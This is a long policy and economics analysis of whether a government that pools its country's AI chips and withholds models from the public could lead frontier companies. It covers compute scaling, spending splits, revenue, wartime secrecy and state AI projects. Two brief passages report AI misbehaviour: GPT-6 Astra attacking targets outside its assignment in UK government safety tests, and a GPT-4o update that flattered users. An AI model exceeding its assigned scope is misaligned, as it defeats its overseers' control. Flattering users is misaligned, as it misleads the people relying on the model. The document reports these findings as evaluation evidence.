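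The result for the frontier depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, which is ten times what Berg and Ho give for the largest training run known in July 2025. OpenAI does not publish the figure. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

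With that lower number and the study's own slope, compute accounts for 1.9 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models. With the study's number, it accounts for 2.9 points, more than the whole rise. The slope is also less steep among the larger half of the major developers' models, where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 points. With both the lower number and this slope, compute accounts for 1.1 points, a little under half of the rise. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and still found compute to be the main driver, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its size.

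For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here, the estimated secret sauce is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But all of their models in the data belong to the larger half, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of their compute from that of their methods. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding ten of them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale remained the largest factor.

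Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with a tenth of the compute of well-supplied rivals probably cannot close the gap through cleverer methods and copying, though it calls the evidence limited.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, disputes the view that scarcity makes developers more inventive. If having less compute were an advantage, it argues, companies would be selling their chips and universities would lead the field. This rebuts the claim that scarcity is an advantage overall, but developers short of chips may still find savings that others overlook.

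### The case for diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues accept that compute improves models but expect the advantage of having more of it to fade. They imagine two developers who each start with a $1,000 training budget. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better methods, which together make each dollar go 3.9 times further every year.

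The gap in loss between the richer and poorer developers' models widens at first. It then shrinks because the richer developer is already close to the minimum possible loss, while the poorer one is still approaching it. The formula puts the widest gap 3.3 years after the start with the Chinchilla exponent, or about ten years after with a smaller exponent from earlier research.

The gap declines slowly, and on the same formula it is still 44 per cent of its maximum after ten years. It also declines only when measured as the difference between the two losses. The ratio of the reducible errors keeps growing, and after ten years the poorer developer's model has about seven times the reducible error of the richer one's. The ratio would matter to someone who needs a model to carry out very long tasks without a mistake.

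Real data give the argument mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and found that their MMLU-Pro scores had converged remarkably. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call this evidence inconclusive.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, have since narrowed its claim. They prove that scores with a ceiling must eventually converge, as long as the poorer developer's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. Without a ceiling, under mild conditions, scores converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and METR's time horizon grows much faster than that. In their example, a software engineer who checks the model's work every few hours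 and wants fewer errors will eventually find cheap models good enough, while one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the largest model.

How much extra compute helps depends on the opponent. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat humans, but it may still help one chess engine beat another. Fogelson and colleagues' theorem excludes contests in which only rank counts, and they say that a tiny advantage could keep the leader winning such contests. Some rivalry between states is probably like this, particularly where one side's attacks have to get past the other's defences.

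A closed programme would also break the forecast's assumption that everyone shares improvements in methods. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the poorer side still catches up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely, but they accept that secrecy could slow it substantially. Gundlach and colleagues predict much faster convergence for people who only run models than for those who train them, but this requires access to the best model or a good imitation, which a closed programme would deny.

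A rival state's compute would grow too. Suppose the leader has 12 times as much compute and both sides quadruple theirs every year. The follower then reaches any given amount of compute about 21 months after the leader. If both also share methods that improve at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, the follower reaches the same effective compute after about 12 months. With a fivefold gap, the delay is 14 months from compute growth alone and 8 months with shared methods. In each case, the delay stays constant as long as the compute ratio does.

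### When the largest run did not give the best model

So far, "compute" has meant the total for one training run, but developers can also use compute in other ways. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, but it was better at many useful tasks. Grogan (2026) argues the extreme case in a preprint, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, and takes this as proof that the best models no longer need massive spending on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

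GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment more than a failure of scaling. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. However, tmychow extrapolated a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted for its pre-training compute.

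Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to what OpenAI did after pre-training. Developers had usually used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, which adapts a model to particular tasks. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training far more productive, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

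Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. A state programme with more chips and no customers to lose might be able to wait, unless it felt the same pressure from a foreign rival.

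OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. The episode therefore does not show that compute had stopped mattering. Before GPT-6 appeared, Epoch AI expected the easy gains from post-training to run out soon, and so expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

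### Which uses gain most from pooling

Final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similarly low share at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Both companies disclosed their compute spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used, chip speed and rental prices. The results are uncertain. They also measure spending, which may understate the final runs' share of the computing because experiments use chips less efficiently.

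The rest of the money goes on experiments, artificial training data and models that never reach the public. A pooled programme could therefore give the final training run a larger share of its compute, as well as having more compute in total. With five times the compute, raising that share from 10 to 20 per cent would give the final run ten times as much and still leave 4.4 times as much for everything else.

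Scaling laws predict a modest gain from using extra compute in the final training run. Pooling compute may matter more for that run as developers approach the limit on how long training can last. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, but there are economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, a limit developers might reach around 2027. After that, developers can make runs larger only by using more chips or using them more efficiently.

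Extra compute could help more with experiments, which use most of developers' compute and are how they find better methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), save proportionally more compute in larger runs. A developer with only enough compute for small tests might miss their value.

The number of good ideas researchers have to test limits how much capability extra compute buys. Salaries give some indication of how scarce such researchers are. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. But the value of having five times as many chips depends largely on how many more experiments each researcher could usefully run, which salaries don't show.

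Reinforcement learning also benefits from more chips, because many copies of a model can attempt problems at the same time. While it was a small part of the training budget, developers could expand it without pooling their chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon rival the whole training budget. After that, the total supply of chips would limit its growth, as would the supply of suitable problems and automatic graders, which take time to build.

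Extra compute comes closest to a proportional return when it is used to run finished models. Five times the chips can run five times as many copies, each as capable as before. Giving one copy more computing time on a single problem yields less. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence of sharply diminishing returns when developers use this method to extend a model's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete.

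Extra copies of a model help most when the work divides easily, such as when thousands of them search different programs for security flaws. A government that mainly wants more work from its existing models could run more copies. To get a better model, it would probably do best to spend its pooled chips on experiments and reinforcement learning before attempting one enormous training run.

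## What is gained and lost by keeping models from the public

A government that had pooled its country's chips could free more of them for research by shutting down the services that run on them. Rivals would also have less to copy or steal. The programme would mainly lose revenue, but also data, reports of faults and help from outsiders.

### How much compute ending service would free

If a developer uses a share r of its compute for development and the rest to serve users, ending all service to users multiplies its development compute by 1/r. A developer that splits its compute evenly between the two would double the amount available for development.

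| Developer and period | Development | Serving users | Multiple if all service ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.45 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | 2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 1.5 |

The first three rows are based on press reports that Epoch AI collected. For 2024, Epoch AI gives $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference. The last row is the newest and the best documented, because it starts from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes the total compute bill ($8.95 billion) and the cost of serving customers ($2.38 billion) from that document, and estimates that free access cost at most another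 $640 million. The remainder includes employees' own use of Claude, so not all of it is strictly research.

OpenAI's multiple for 2025 is less certain. Ed Zitron obtained the company's accounts for that year, and *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, breaks down the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Of that, $10.59 billion went to research and development, which would make the multiple about 1.6. The research firm Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025. If the rest of the $16.3 billion in cloud spending reported in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) went to research and development, the multiple would be 2.1.

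These figures measure spending, and a dollar of serving may buy more or less computing than a dollar of research. Some of the chips used for serving may also be hard to reassign to research. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that serving those customers took roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may not have enough control over such machines to reassign them. A government with requisition powers could reassign them, and could also take the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, so taking them could raise OpenAI's multiple for 2025 from 2 to as much as 2.5.

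For a developer whose compute quadruples every year, multiplying development compute by 1.5 is equivalent to about three and a half months of growth, and doubling it is equivalent to six months. Under the Chinchilla formula with its original exponents, making a training run 1.5 times as large cuts reducible error by 6 per cent, and making it twice as large cuts it by 10 per cent. The cut would be larger if all the freed chips went into the final training run. If that run normally used a tenth of development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic's multiple of 1.5 would make it six times as large and cut reducible error by 24 per cent.

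Keeping models from the public also multiplies whatever advantage the state gains by pooling compute. If pooling gave a state programme five times the total compute of the largest company, and that company used half its chips to serve users, a programme that served no users would have ten times the company's research compute. Most of that advantage would still come from pooling, since serving no users only doubles it.

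### What the customers pay for

Anthropic's accounts suggest that selling access currently earns a developer enough to buy far more compute than it uses up. The chips that served users in the first half of 2026 cost about $3.0 billion. Revenue was $16.29 billion, and Tom's Hardware calculates that 66 per cent of it, or $10.8 billion, was left after serving costs, marketing and fees to partners. That is enough to buy about three and a half times the compute that ending service would have freed.

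The money helps only if a developer can buy chips with it. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so it may value an extra chip above the market price. It was still able to buy more compute at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. In a severe shortage, a developer's only quick source of extra compute might be the chips already serving its customers.

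Investors in effect paid for OpenAI's $19.18 billion of research and development in 2025. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, by Jacobs, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, which was slightly less than the combined cost of providing the products ($7.5 billion) and of sales and marketing ($5.73 billion). Investors presumably funded the research because they expected sales to grow, so if OpenAI had kept its models from the public, it would probably have lost its investors along with its customers.

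Not all the revenue figures are equally reliable:

| Developer and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Unaudited, from Sacra |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year figure from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Unaudited, from the amended prospectus |

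Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified the leaked accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Multiplying the latest quarters by four gives $68 billion a year for Anthropic and $27 billion for OpenAI, or $95 billion together. The OpenAI figure is probably out of date. Sacra gives an annualised rate of $40 billion for July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. Using the Axios figure would bring the total to about $138 billion.

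A state that closed Anthropic's and OpenAI's services would not need to replace all of their revenue, since it would save on sales, marketing and partners' fees, but it would have to pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Together these come to about $90 billion, or 0.3 per cent of US GDP, which is less than the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 per cent. A budget the size of Apollo's, $244 billion, would easily cover it.

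Keeping up with the growth would be much harder. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. One more year at those rates would bring the total to about $310 billion, which is more than the Apollo-sized budget. This may be too high, because only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's existing commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and fourfold growth would require many new contracts. Even that sum is more than half of what the Manhattan Project would cost per year today at its peak share of the economy.

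If a closed developer's compute grows more slowly than an open rival's, it will eventually lose the advantage it gained by closing. Suppose two developers start with the same chips, and one closes its services and gets 1.5 times the other's research compute. If the open developer's compute quadruples each year while the closed one's triples, the open developer has more research compute after 17 months. If the closed one's only doubles, the open developer passes it after seven months. A state programme could easily fall behind in this way if a legislature sets its budget once a year, although private funding is not assured either. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and that price cuts and discounts reduced its sales by about $600 million.

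Keeping models from the public looks cheaper for China than for the United States, at least in money, because China would have much less revenue to give up. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. On the figures above, that would be roughly $10–14 billion a year, compared with the $107 billion a year that Beijing plans to invest in information infrastructure.

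### What users and outsiders contribute

Developers also learn from the way people use their models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 mainly on requests from OpenAI's customers. Contractors wrote example answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to others. They then preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so good data on what users wanted made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

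The customers supplied the questions and the contractors supplied the judgements. A state can hire contractors too, and it can collect requests from its own soldiers, analysts and engineers, which might suit its purposes better than the public's. It would have more trouble matching the variety of requests that ChatGPT receives from what Jacobs reports as more than 900 million weekly users. RAND's broader point that use in the economy strengthens a lead by funding reinvestment applies even if the data are easy to replace.

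Scale matters most for finding rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in ten million conversations. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 90 times a week. Among 10,000 officials who each had 50 conversations a week, it would appear about once every 20 weeks, and the official who encountered it might not notice.

Users also sometimes find common faults that a developer's tests have missed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Public complaints led OpenAI to start withdrawing the update within days. A closed programme could use some of its freed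 chips to simulate users, but simulated users will tend to miss faults that their designers didn't think of.

Outside researchers correct mistakes in published work. Besiroglu and colleagues could find the fitting error in the Chinchilla constants only because DeepMind had published its formula and a chart of its results. A closed programme would lose such corrections, but it could still read everything that universities and foreign companies publish while contributing nothing, at least until they stopped publishing too.

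Secrecy may also raise the cost of hiring researchers. Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer lower pay. A programme that forbids publication would probably have to pay more or lose people who want a public reputation. The effect may be smaller in AI than in biology, since the leading companies already hire many researchers whose best work stays private. Having to move to a secure site and undergo government vetting might deter more of them than the ban on publishing.

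### Evidence from wartime patents

The closest historical test of compulsory secrecy comes from the Second World War. The US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, particularly in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Each order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended.

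*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) uses this episode to study how secrecy affected later invention. The orders fell more heavily on some classes of technology than on others, and ended together for reasons unrelated to any one invention, so Gross could compare how patenting changed in the affected classes and elsewhere. He found that invention shifted away from the affected classes and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use and made it less likely that others would build on the inventions, but they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

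The finding about follow-on work applies only partly to AI. A secrecy order kept an invention from nearly everyone who might have improved it, whereas a state programme would bring together researchers from the leading laboratories, who could then see methods that their employers now hide from one another. Outsiders would lose access to more research, but they would lose less than in the 1940s because the leading companies have already stopped publishing many of their methods.

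Gross's finding that inventors shifted away from affected fields may apply more closely to AI. Those inventors stood to lose the commercial value of their work, and investors in AI start-ups and chip companies would be in a similar position if a government could shut down any product that became too capable. They might move their money to other fields or countries. A programme that paid its own researchers and bought its own chips would be partly protected, but it would still depend on private suppliers.

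Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that a much milder restriction caused lasting harm. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public genome project did, and it charged for access to the data for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Williams estimates that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20–30 per cent. But outsiders bore most of that loss, and a state concerned mainly with its position relative to rivals might accept a similar loss if foreigners bore enough of it.

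### The companies' own closed models

Companies already keep some of their strongest capabilities from the public. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. METR evaluated an early version in March and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, on sale since February. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap between 12 and 16 hours is a lead of about seven weeks. The real lead may have been longer, since METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

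The public waited somewhat longer than seven weeks. Anthropic published a joint safety report for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, between 10 and 14 weeks after METR's evaluation. If Fable 5, the version for general customers, was at least as capable as the preview, then the preview was ahead of what the public could use for roughly that long.

Anthropic has since put more restrictions on particular uses than on the model itself. According to Observer, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, on the same day in November. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. For most other work, Mythos may have no advantage over Fable.

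OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September. The version for general customers refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with the filters for such requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

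This is an imperfect measure of the lead because nobody had asked for the attacks, so the rates reflect the models' willingness as well as their skill. It is also hard to say how long the lead will last. OpenAI plans to widen access gradually, but the public version might keep refusing the most dangerous requests indefinitely. Meanwhile, the public could use almost all of Astra's other abilities.

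The third case is closer to a fully closed model. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics* (2026). In September it had announced a result from the same model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, so it had the model for at least several weeks without releasing it. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

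Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far this model was ahead of the public ones. The manuscripts alone are not enough to tell, because a large number of new results could come from a much better model or from running a slightly better one on thousands of problems for a long time. The usual test, Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics problems, is of little help because Astra had already scored 97.6 per cent on its hardest tier. One way to find out would be to give this model and the public ones the same open problems.

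Companies, like states, can therefore keep their best models from the public. The measurable lead in these cases was weeks or a few months. Both companies kept selling other models while they withheld their best ones, so they could use a new model internally without giving up the revenue that paid for it. A government could afford to withhold every model for years, because it can raise taxes or borrow instead of selling access.

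The programme could also copy the companies and keep only its newest model secret, while they went on selling the previous one. At Anthropic's split for early 2026, it would forgo the increase of up to 50 per cent in research compute but keep most of the revenue for as long as customers still wanted the older model. Keeping those customers would become harder if foreign companies offered a better model.

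## How governments have controlled and used AI compute so far

A government that could do without customers would still need to turn its chips into good models. No state has yet run an AI project with more compute than the leading companies have, so the evidence on how well such a project would do comes from smaller ones.

### Models trained with public money

Governments have paid for several large language models since 2021. The table compares five of them with the largest commercial training run known at the time. Most of the compute figures come from the approximation used earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

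| Model | Main backer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest known commercial run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | April 2021 | about 5 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 | 6-fold |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI, China | June 2021 | unpublished | GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 | unknown |
| BLOOM | France | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Google's PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 6-fold |
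| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 5-fold |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 3, 4 × 10^26 | 60-fold |

The two Chinese models were the earliest. Peng Cheng Laboratory built PanGu-α with Huawei, using 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. It had 200 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, a hundredth of the amount implied by the later Chinchilla ratio. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but it used only a small share of them for each token, so the total is a poor guide to its compute or ability.

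More than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers, built BLOOM in a collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. French public agencies gave them time on the state supercomputer Jean Zay, where they trained the model on 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months. BLOOM covered 46 human languages. In HELM, a Stanford comparison that tested mainly English, it scored below the original GPT-3, which was two years older.

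Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute instead rented up to 4,096 chips from Amazon to train Falcon 180B. Its developers ranked the model behind GPT-4 and close to Google's PaLM 2. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, Falcon scored about 70 per cent and GPT-4 about 86. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released two months before Falcon, scored about 69 per cent with less than a quarter of the compute, so Falcon's extra compute brought little benefit on this test.

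The language model Apertus offers the fairest comparison of a public team with a private one. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer. It has as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, learned from about as many tokens, and scored about the same on the Apertus team's tests of general language understanding. It therefore took about the same compute, but it came out 14 months later, when better methods were available. The team caused some of the delay itself by leaving out data whose owners had objected to AI training and devoting about 40 per cent of the text to languages other than English.

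By September 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5, and Apertus was far behind the frontier. Compute alone would explain much of this gap. Under the Chinchilla formula with its original exponents, 60 times the compute removes about 47 per cent of the reducible error, even with no change in methods. These five projects are therefore weak evidence of what a state with the most chips in the world could do.

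These cases are better evidence about staffing and procurement. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, went on to found Moonshot AI. Both companies now make leading Chinese open-weight models. China's state laboratory thus helped train people whose companies built stronger models than it did. The Emirati institute rented compute instead of waiting for a state supercomputer, which governments with enough money can do. The French and Swiss teams had to borrow time on machines that serve many sciences.

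Glenn Lockwood, who worked at a US national laboratory before joining Microsoft, thinks these handicaps are permanent. He argues in his personal notes that governments choose data centre sites for political reasons, that their budgets vary too much for them to keep partners and staff, and that only officials consider a 50-megawatt site large. He also thinks companies are under more pressure because they have paying customers. An AI company can lose a fortune if its supercomputer is late, while researchers waiting for a scientific one wait another six or twelve months.

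His complaints about budgets and sites would matter less in a well-funded national emergency, but pay might remain a problem. The standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than OpenAI and Anthropic pay even junior research scientists. But contractors run most of the US national laboratories and do not have to follow that scale, so the government could pay more through them.

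### The Genesis Mission

The US government's largest AI project is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), an executive order of 24 November, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The platform is to include "domain-specific foundation models", meaning models for particular sciences, but the order does not call for a general model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. All of the work is subject to funding from Congress.

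In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 teams from 342 institutions to use its Genesis Mission platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that they work on problems such as chip design, mineral extraction and fusion, and that the largest award is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. A "Model Access Gateway" lets the teams use existing frontier models of their choice without a separate purchase. The number of projects has since grown to 297, and according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the teams typically own what they invent, while the government gets rights to use it.

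Through the platform, the government buys from the AI companies and, to some extent, receives gifts from them. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Some of the contributions are small, such as Microsoft's $60 million, which *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) calls "a mere drop in the bucket".

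About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, not all of it for computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested that much every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and quotes Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, as saying "we're limited". A Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three offices.

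Lux, the first machine built for the Genesis mission, is small by commercial standards. It opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 and has just over 4,000 AMD chips. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* gives its peak 8-bit speed as 20 exaflops (2 × 10^19 operations a second), equal to about 10,000 H100s. OpenAI had more than 170 times as much computing power a year earlier. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Lux could still perform as many operations in about 29 days as GPT-4's training run required. But Genesis gets only half its time, and The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that AMD, which helped pay for the machine, gets the rest.

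*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) describes plans for a much larger machine, with 100,000 GPUs, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It resembles, and may be the same project as, Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reported in October 2025. Each Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

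Over 100 days, the whole machine could deliver about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the estimated training compute of Grok 3. A government that controlled all of it could attempt a training run that would have set a record in 2025. However, Argonne expects private investors to contribute at least $6 billion in the first 18 months, and is asking whether organisations want to reserve some of the capacity. It also intends the centre for science, engineering and medicine, so many groups would be competing for time.

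The programme's one general scientific model, Genesis-Science-1, is planned as an open-weight model. Arcee AI (2026), a private company, announced in July that it would find the compute, train the model and release its weights to the public. The department and its laboratories are to supply data, set tasks and judge the results. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters and uses only some of them at a time. The department has since asked other organisations to contribute open-weight models too, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026).

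*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, is responsible for the mission's classified AI development. The agency will get two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, with full deployment due in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). The Pentagon mostly buys its AI models, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

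Neither the Energy Department nor the Pentagon has announced that it is training a frontier model. A classified programme might exist, but utilities, chip suppliers and satellite analysts would probably notice one the size of OpenAI's. A smaller secret project, such as adapting a company's model for weapons work, would be much easier to hide.

### Moves towards control in 2026

The US government's most direct threat to a leading laboratory came in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission for all lawful uses and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of military contractors' work. Anthropic challenged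 the designation in court.

Hegseth's threat did not settle whether the act's power to compel defence contracts extends to making a company remove limits from a model or supply a version it does not sell. If he had succeeded, the Pentagon could have used an existing model more freely, but to build a better one, the government would have to use the act to take chips. Punishing Anthropic reduced the government's access to a frontier model, although by October the company was contributing to the Genesis Mission.

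The dispute prompted warnings of nationalisation. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, predicted this would happen if AI companies destroyed office jobs while refusing to work with the military.

Proposals for public ownership have since come from across American politics, but most are more about money than control. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) also describes a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public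 to own half of each large AI company.

A 5 per cent holding would normally give the government a share of any dividends and some votes, but far too few to decide how a company uses its chips. Half the shares might give it control, depending on how the votes were divided. The government already has a similarly small stake in the chipmaker Intel, of which it took 9.9 per cent in August 2025. In November 2026 Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

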